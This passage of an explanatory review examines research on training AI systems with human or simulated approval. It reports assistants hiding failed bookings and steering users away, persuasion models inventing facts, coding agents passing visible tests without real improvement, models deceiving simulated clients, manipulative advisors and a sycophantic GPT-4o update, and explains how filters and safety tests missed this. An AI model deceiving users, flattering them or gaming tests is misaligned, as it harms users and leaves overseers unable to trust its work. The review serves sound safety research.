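Williams and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on the simulated users being typical, because a small minority of real users who give such feedback would be enough. The 2% result supports this for the therapy setting, the only one in which they varied the proportion. But the result depends on a clear cue and a rating model that reliably rewards encouragement. Real users' ratings are noisier, and many people never rate anything. Evidence about the effect of real ratings has to come from deployed products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI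 withdrew in 2025.

### Safety training, filters and standard tests

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

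In the booking setting, the filter model could see the tool calls and the errors, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. With the filter in place, the assistant no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had worked, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter still often let this through, because it failed to recognise a polite question about the weather as a way of hiding an error.

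In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter can judge individual examples accurately and still not prevent a model from learning harmful behavior from the set as a whole.

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often stayed about the same after training, even when every user had been gameable. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, scores matched the original model's. Mixing safety data into the training raised models' scores on these tests, sometimes above their level before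 any training on user feedback, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued.

A likely reason is that the tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. But the habits also appeared outside the situations used in training, as when a model trained only in the advice setting lied about bookings. A developer could look for such habits by examining conversations like those used in training, but outside testers usually can't access those conversations.

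Asking the therapy model to reason before answering did little to prevent harmful advice either. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified such advice as good for the user. The researchers saw only one case in which reasoning led it to give safe advice to a gameable user.

The harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards. A more capable model may start with stronger habits of honesty, but it may also be better at predicting what a user will reward.

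### Training on an audience's comments

Unlike a thumbs-up, a written comment can show what the user liked. El and Zou provide the most direct test of whether such comments change the balance between success and harm. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive and stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

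GPT-4o-mini played the 20 characters in the audience, including a washed-up British actor and a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto. Each character read two messages, wrote down their thoughts about both and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. The simpler one keeps the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to produce them. The other does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member wrote. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

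loss = −log P(preferred message | source) − λ × sum over the audience of log P(comment | source, both messages),

where λ sets the weight of the comments and was 1 in the experiments. The comments don't tell the model to revise a particular message, as the manager's comment about the sales report did. The idea is that a model that can predict why people like a pitch will write better ones.

The audience saw only the two messages. Characters shopping for a watch case couldn't read the original product description, and voters couldn't read the candidate's biography. In one example, the model trained on comments advertised a case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the description didn't mention silicone. A shopper could write that silicone sounded comfortable, but couldn't tell that the model had made it up.

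### Gains and harms side by side

El and Zou measured success by having each trained model compete against its original version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. To measure harm, they used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source. In the table, "choices" means training only on the preferred messages, and "comments" means also training the model to predict the comments.

| Harm measured | Model | Win rate, choices | Win rate, comments | Harm before training | Harm, choices | Harm, comments |
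|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
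| Elections: populism | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

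Harm increased in nine of the ten rows. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with comments even as the posts became more popular. So training on the approval of an audience that can't check the facts doesn't always produce more errors.

The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 posts. Some other changes involve very few messages. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40% with comments, but that is only about four more pitches, and repeated runs of the GPT-4o check on the original model's pitches varied by around a fifth. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, but this doesn't show how much the harm would vary if they repeated the training.

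The measures also cover different kinds of harm. "Disinformation" meant any figure that wasn't in the source, so it included a post that changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back", which voters could easily see. Only the invented facts and misleading product claims are convincing errors.

On average, models trained with comments did slightly better than those trained on choices alone, winning 50.2% of direct contests in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media. The advantage mostly disappeared when El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini, the model that also played the audience. Harm rose by about the same amount under both methods, averaging 0.95 percentage points with choices and 1.02 with comments across the ten rows. One would expect these results if the comments gave the models more information about the audience's tastes but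 none about the facts, which the audience couldn't check.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Popularity rose again, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, while election disinformation stayed about the same on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The harm from such training therefore depends partly on details of the audience that have little to do with what the audience can observe.

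### Did the falsehoods earn the approval?

El and Zou also checked whether real people shared the simulated shoppers' preferences. They showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated all 925 judgments as independent, although they came from the same 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

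This check shows that the model became more persuasive to people, but not that people were rewarding its false claims. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Even if each of those extra pitches turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in the simulation. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing. The small rise in false claims may have been a by-product of a more enthusiastic style, and may not have won any approval itself.

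A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), examined more closely which tactics persuade a simulated listener. It used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the change in that probability over three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, so the training used no written comments.

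With a sceptical juror, Qwen3-4B raised the probability of conviction from 10% to 59% before training and from 10% to 96% after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Because every trial came with a list of evidence, the researchers could identify these claims more reliably than in an open-ended debate.

Wei and colleagues then looked for tactics associated with greater persuasion in 8,800 trials, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change their belief, and false information were among the most strongly associated. Logical argument was also associated with greater persuasion. These are correlations, but they support premise 4 more directly than El and Zou's results do, because they link the false claims themselves to higher reward. They also suggest that honest tactics would have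 earned reward, and that nothing in the training favored them over dishonest ones.

Some of the invented claims seem to have been mistakes. When the researchers asked the prosecutor model, outside the trial, whether its invented claims were facts about the case, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did. Training the model to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at doing so, but it still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics in court as before.

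A penalty for such tactics worked better. Another model compared the arguments with the evidence and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each prohibited tactic it found. This more than halved the number of prohibited tactics, although it reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. Training with the penalty, and with instructions listing acceptable and unacceptable tactics, increased Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror by about 27%, compared with about 75% for training on persuasion alone. Developers who choose models by how well they persuade therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out.

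### Models that revise their work without retraining

Feedback can also make approval and quality diverge while a model is working, without changing its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. One copy of a language model scored and commented on each essay, and another copy used that feedback to revise it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities graded the different versions using the same criteria.

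With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round while the model's stayed high. The two kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores improved in the later rounds.

The judge could read the whole essay, so a partial view can't explain the gap. It seems to have mattered more that the writer and the judge shared the same history of drafts and comments. When they saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time also gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and a judge built on the same model make the same mistakes about quality and reinforce them over successive rounds.

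They also describe a study of side effects, done by a different group in the same period. A model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement among simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. The model was achieving its main goal while something outside that goal got worse, as with the deleted backup in the sales report example.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) found similar problems when three frontier models acted as coding agents, repeatedly revising programs based on test results. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, more realistic set. The share of runs that improved on the visible tests without improving on the hidden ones rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on one benchmark, but had no consistent effect on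 another and sometimes made it worse.

Larger models have also learned to deceive simulated clients more often. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro competed for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, while GPT-4o, playing the client, saw only what the bidders told it. After one bidding session, a model read the transcript and rewrote its strategy. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its messages that were deceptive rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of deceptive messages rose from 52% to 68%.

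Before the revision, every model already made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions. The revision therefore increased existing deception, and part of the rise in win rates may have come from other improvements in bidding. Ying and colleagues also told the models to revise their strategies towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, and the share of its messages that contained deception fell to about 40%. But it made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four when it revised its strategy without that instruction.

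## Experiments that compare ratings with later outcomes

These experiments ended once the simulated users had rated a message or a conversation. Other studies have compared people's opinions of an AI system's help with how good the help was.

An evaluator can approve harmful work because the harm isn't visible yet, like the refunds missing from the sales report, or because they see the harm but don't recognise it, like the inflated revenue figure. The refunds will eventually show up in the accounts, but the manager could see the wrong revenue figure every week for a year without questioning it.

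### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to predict how it will work out. *RLHS*, the paper on training with simulated hindsight, argues that the advice itself can distort this prediction. A shop's chatbot can raise its rating by helping customers choose better products or by making them too optimistic about a bad one.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. The paper scores a purchase that fails the customer's requirement at −1, no purchase at 0, and the cheapest product that meets the requirement at 1. The customer therefore expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying the television, whereas an honest answer would have left them expecting 0. If ratings follow expectations, the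 lie gets the better rating. But when the television arrives without 8K, the purchase scores −1, which is worse than the 0 that would have followed from an honest answer.

The paper calls the customer's prediction the *foresight value*:

foresight value = sum over states s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z).

Here z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, b(s | z) is the probability they give to the world being in state s, and EU(s, z) is the benefit they can really expect in that state. The chatbot affects z, which appears in both EU and b. Customers act on what they believe, so good advice raises EU by leading to better purchases. But the chatbot can also raise the rating through b, just by making the customer more hopeful.

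The *hindsight value* replaces b with the predictions of a *world model*, here a language model that simulates what happens next. After the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, the world model simulates the result, and then the evaluator rates the service. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The researchers argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says.

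That argument works better for what a chatbot says than for what an agent does. If the world model doesn't include the fact that staff enter refunds late, it will predict that the old script and the faster one will produce equally accurate accounts. The evaluator will then prefer the faster script, as the manager did.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. The researchers multiply the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, so that later consequences count for less. They prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

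γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, two policies can differ by at most 10 points in total. Looking 10 steps ahead could still miss up to 3.1 of those points, but looking 50 steps ahead would miss at most 0.05. The guarantee depends on the discount, which also makes late harms seem small. If each step is a week, a backup that nobody needs for three years hardly counts.

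### Shopping with and without hindsight

The researchers tested the idea by training small Llama models to advise customers on televisions, laptops and other products. The chatbot could see eight features of each product, such as its resolution or screen size, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

Ordinary training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers happier but their purchases worse. Llama-2-7B finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. True utility uses the scores above, except that a suitable product earns only a fraction of a point if a cheaper one would also have been suitable. Hindsight training produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by immediate ratings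 would have picked the one that led to worse purchases. Hindsight training still raised true utility to 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online, gave each a shopping task with a requirement such as 8K resolution, and assigned half to each version of a Llama-3-8B chatbot. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

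| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05, which is well within chance with about 100 people using each chatbot. A person's first rating did not correlate significantly with how well their purchase turned out for the chatbot with ordinary training (p = 0.47), but it did for the chatbot with hindsight training.

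This is good evidence for premise 3, that some harms don't lower approval, because real people rated both chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, that harm can earn extra approval, because the simulated customers strongly preferred the misleading chatbot but real people preferred it only slightly. Training on people's immediate ratings would therefore have done little to make the chatbot more or less honest. However, the simulated evaluator bore some resemblance to real customers. In a separate test with ten scenarios, it always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people.

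The shopping study measures harm that customers can't yet see when they give a rating. They couldn't check the resolution when they first rated, but learning a single fact afterwards changed their minds. The remedy is to ask for the rating later, or to simulate the outcome before asking.

The experiments tested this remedy under favourable conditions. The models were small, the participants had at most two rounds of questions, and the outcome depended on whether a product had a particular feature. A world model can predict that outcome far more easily than a year of bookkeeping. The researchers say that longer chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation. Developers could wait for real outcomes instead, but a company like Cursor can update its model every five hours, so some outcomes would arrive hundreds of updates later.

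### Outcomes that hindsight doesn't reveal

Customers learn from an outcome about the product they bought, but not necessarily about the ones they passed over. In one failure from the paper, a customer choosing among three dishwashers needs adjustable racks, which the $950 and $770 models both have. The chatbot with hindsight training says that only the $950 model meets the requirement, and the customer buys it. Its racks are adjustable, so the customer has no reason to complain, although they paid $180 too much. The researchers call this *partial hindsight*. An evaluator with full information about every product could have penalised the omission.

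People who bought nothing in the human study received no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would have kept its first rating. Later ratings would likewise be no better at detecting when Williams and colleagues' booking assistant talked users out of a trip.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied bad advice that people had a reasonable chance of recognising at the time. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 under a new title. The 233 participants each considered three imaginary decisions, either about shopping or about emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. They rated four options, discussed them with an AI advisor for at least ten turns and rated them again.

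Each decision had one option designed to be best. In the shopping decisions, one of the bad options looked like a scam, with an unusually low price and few or no reviews. Another cost more than the budget and had features the buyer didn't need, and a third had a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional decisions, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the bad ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

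All three advisors were versions of GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. The third had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation tactics. All three also had a profile of the user's personality.

| Result | Neutral advisor | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
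|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the advisor helpful, shopping | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the advisor helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, shopping | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

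The first two rows are based on counts of decisions, and the others on counts of people. The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral advisor in shopping, but only the 28.3% in the results section is consistent with the average the researchers report across all three advisors.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the effect in the journal version was up to 38 percentage points for shopping and 20 for emotional decisions, and that the odds of preferring a bad option rose five to eight times. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports this as people choosing bad options five to eight times as often, which is a much larger effect. In the preprint's shopping figures, for example, the odds of a harmful switch rose about fourfold while the rate only doubled.

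Most people called even the manipulative advisors helpful, but in the shopping decisions the neutral advisor was rated 11 points higher than the advisor with only a hidden aim. Training on those ratings would favour honest advice, though the difference amounts to only about four people in groups of around 39. In the emotional decisions, the two advisors were less than a point apart, so the ratings were almost no basis for preferring the neutral one.

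The tactics made the advisor less popular, and people made harmful choices at about the same rate. People also noticed the tactics more often, at least when shopping. If developers trained this advisor on users' ratings, it would probably drop the tactics but keep steering people towards bad options. Sabour and colleagues didn't test this, because their advisors followed instructions and didn't learn from the ratings.

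The shopping part of the study mostly measures harm that people could have seen but didn't recognise. The options came with warning signs, such as missing reviews or a price above the budget, and honest help made those signs easier to use. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of shopping decisions with the neutral advisor, compared with about 5% with either manipulative advisor. An independent second opinion before deciding could have helped them, either from another person or from an AI critic that had read the same product descriptions.

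Simulated hindsight would also expose the scam, since the product would never arrive. It would help less with the emotional decisions, because someone who avoids a friend after a fight may see the friendship fade without connecting this to the advice. The study can't show whether that happens, because the decisions were imaginary and an option counted as "harmful" only because the researchers designed it to be worse. Participants also lost no money by choosing badly, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own purchases.

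### Do warnings or expertise help?

*When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same stock index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice didn't help them choose better.

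*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) describes a study of over 2,500 people in which writing software offered one-sided suggestions for completing sentences in essays on topics such as the death penalty. People's opinions moved toward the suggestions without their noticing. Here too, a warning beforehand did not prevent the shift, and neither did an explanation afterwards.

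This may be because a general warning doesn't identify the error. A customer who knows that the bank profits from one fund still has to work out which fund pays more. Zhu and colleagues had more success in their study of AI explanations when a stronger model marked the specific false claims.

Expert evaluators don't always notice how an agent affects their judgement, even though they should be better at finding specific errors. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis included four choices between two defensible methods. The researchers tossed a coin to decide which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

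The experts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both methods were defensible and the agent's arguments were honest, so this isn't evidence of harm. The experts may simply have found those arguments convincing. But the result does suggest that written feedback can miss an agent's influence, because an expert who doesn't realise that the agent influenced a decision is unlikely to mention it. Training then has no feedback with which to correct that influence. A developer could detect it by randomly varying the agent's preference, as the researchers did, and checking whether the experts'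 conclusions change too.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sabour and colleagues secretly instructed the advisors in their study to give bad advice, but sycophantic advice can harm people without such an instruction. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that people trusted sycophantic AI advice more, although it made them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

This result is closer to premise 4 than the results with manipulative advisors are, because people put more trust in the advice that made them less willing to make peace. Developers who train on that trust would therefore reward the harmful behaviour. Users could also read the chatbot's whole answer, and they usually know more about their own conflicts than a chatbot does.

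Much of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the advice. Users may also be less likely to recognise the harm because the advice has persuaded them that they were right. The study therefore mainly measures harm that is visible but unrecognised. Being less willing to apologise is only a warning sign, and damage to a relationship may take months to appear.

Asking the same user for another rating later may not solve the problem. A customer whose television lacks 8K can see that the chatbot's advice was wrong, but someone whose friend has stopped calling may take this as proof that the friend was unreasonable and rate the chatbot even higher. An evaluator who hears from both people in the conflict would have a better chance of noticing if the advice was bad.

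### When the request for feedback comes

People can also notice a danger but leave it out of their ratings. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether this omission depends on who starts the feedback. In their virtual-reality workshop, 44 people sorted objects into crates while a robot carried the crates to and from them and two more robots worked in the background. Participants always gave feedback by answering the same question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

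For 21 participants, the question appeared after every third crate that the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they wanted. The researchers compared the answers with a questionnaire about how safe people had felt during the session. They also measured the physical threat from the robot's movements in the five seconds before each answer. The threat score was 1 divided by the number of seconds until a collision at the current speed, so a robot two seconds from hitting someone would score 0.5.

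Participants prompted for feedback gave an average of 9.2 answers, 93% of them positive. Those who volunteered feedback gave an average of 5.2 answers, 78% of them positive. The volunteers therefore gave roughly twice as many thumbs-downs per person, about 1.2 compared with 0.6.

Volunteered feedback also matched people's reported feelings of safety better than prompted feedback did. The evidence is fairly clear, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Volunteered feedback also seemed more sensitive to physical threat, meaning how close the robot came to hitting the person, but this evidence was weaker because the range of plausible values for the difference included zero. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of feedback for threats to the other two robots.

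This experiment measures failure to report harm more than failure to recognise it. Someone who felt uneasy when the robot passed too close might have calmed down by the time the question appeared, or might have answered only about the last few seconds. Asking even later would make the ratings less accurate, whereas in the shopping study later ratings were more accurate. The remedy here is to let people give feedback as soon as something bothers them.

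The design of the prompt may explain part of the result. It appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a good mood. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, and Coroiu and colleagues point out that this made the distance always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too close. The participants worked at the research institutes that ran the study, and nobody trained a robot on their answers.

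Prompting appeals to developers because it produced nearly twice as much feedback without clearly increasing mental effort. In this experiment, however, the larger dataset would have been less informative about safety. Volunteered feedback also has gaps. The researchers had to exclude four more participants who gave none, and a person busy sorting crates can't report a robot that passes behind them.

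The simulation logged the robots' movements whether or not anyone was watching. A developer could use a log like this to penalise dangerous movements without asking anyone for a rating, but would still have to ask people how safe they felt, because the log doesn't record that.

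## Records from deployed assistants and coding agents

AI companies have ratings from very large numbers of real users and logs of what the system did, a combination laboratory researchers can't match. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each published findings from these records. All three were reporting on their own products, and none published a controlled comparison of how much harm a model does with and without training on user feedback. Their accounts are good evidence that certain behaviour occurred and of how users reacted, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

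### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

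OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

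A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the reward and ratings 20%, flattery loses 0.4 points overall, and training discourages it. Changing the split to 60% and 40% gives flattery a net gain of 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

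Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly raised. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

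The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it again measured approval, through thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on it. The testers were more useful because they knew the guidelines well and judged the model partly against them, but they had only an impression to offer, and the numbers were favourable.

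OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. User feedback contributed to this decision, even though users' ratings had probably helped to cause the fault. The ratings and the later feedback may have differed because people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later.

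OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits that reading. It says OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account, published within days, is more tentative. It calls its findings an early assessment, says that each of the changes "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Training on thumbs ratings plausibly caused harm, but neither account compares the update with a version that lacked the new signal, so other changes in the same update could explain some or all of it.

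The episode is evidence about answers that users could read in full and liked. The harms that worried OpenAI, such as emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, would have happened mostly outside the chat, and neither account includes an estimate of how many people they affected.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results look good. The promise to block releases would have stopped the April update if managers had taken the testers seriously. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction helps only with harms that users eventually recognise.

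### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic's records give some idea of how often users don't recognise these consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for *situational disempowerment*, meaning that a person has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

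A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated each conversation from none to severe in three categories. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgments, it is severe if a user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and milder if they regularly ask Claude whether they are a good person. For actions, it is severe if a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

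Claude models did the rating, which kept the conversations private. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The rates are approximate, because that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

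Severe cases were rare in all three categories, while Anthropic puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

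To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a second dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential, December sample | Ratings when potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when the harm seemed to have happened |
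|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

The third column supports premise 4, since conversations with more potential for harm received more approval. A company that trained directly on these ratings could reinforce whatever made the conversations risky. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Laboratory studies of sycophancy have found the same kind of approval.

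However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who comes to Claude with a theory about being followed may be more inclined than other users to click thumbs-up. People who rate conversations are also unusual, and they rate the whole conversation rather than just the risky part. The pattern was consistent across topics, though, which makes it less likely that a few popular subjects produced it.

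Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings in the last column to how they identified these cases. They often relied on a user's regret to tell that an action had gone against the user's values, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. In typical cases involving actions, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The column therefore may not show that people generally change their minds once they act on bad advice. It leaves out users who were sorry but never came back to say so, and those who never realised that anything was wrong.

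The same problem affects the result for beliefs, but in the opposite direction. The researchers identified these cases partly through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users make. Still, some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of their new beliefs, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would not help with users like these.

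In the December sample, the researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and to actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no such cases for value judgments there, although the rated conversations did include some. They consider these figures a lower bound, since harm can occur without anyone mentioning it to Claude.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025. Newer models or changes in who gave feedback may have contributed. Users may also have complained less about simple failures as Claude improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

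### Does the reward model discourage such answers?

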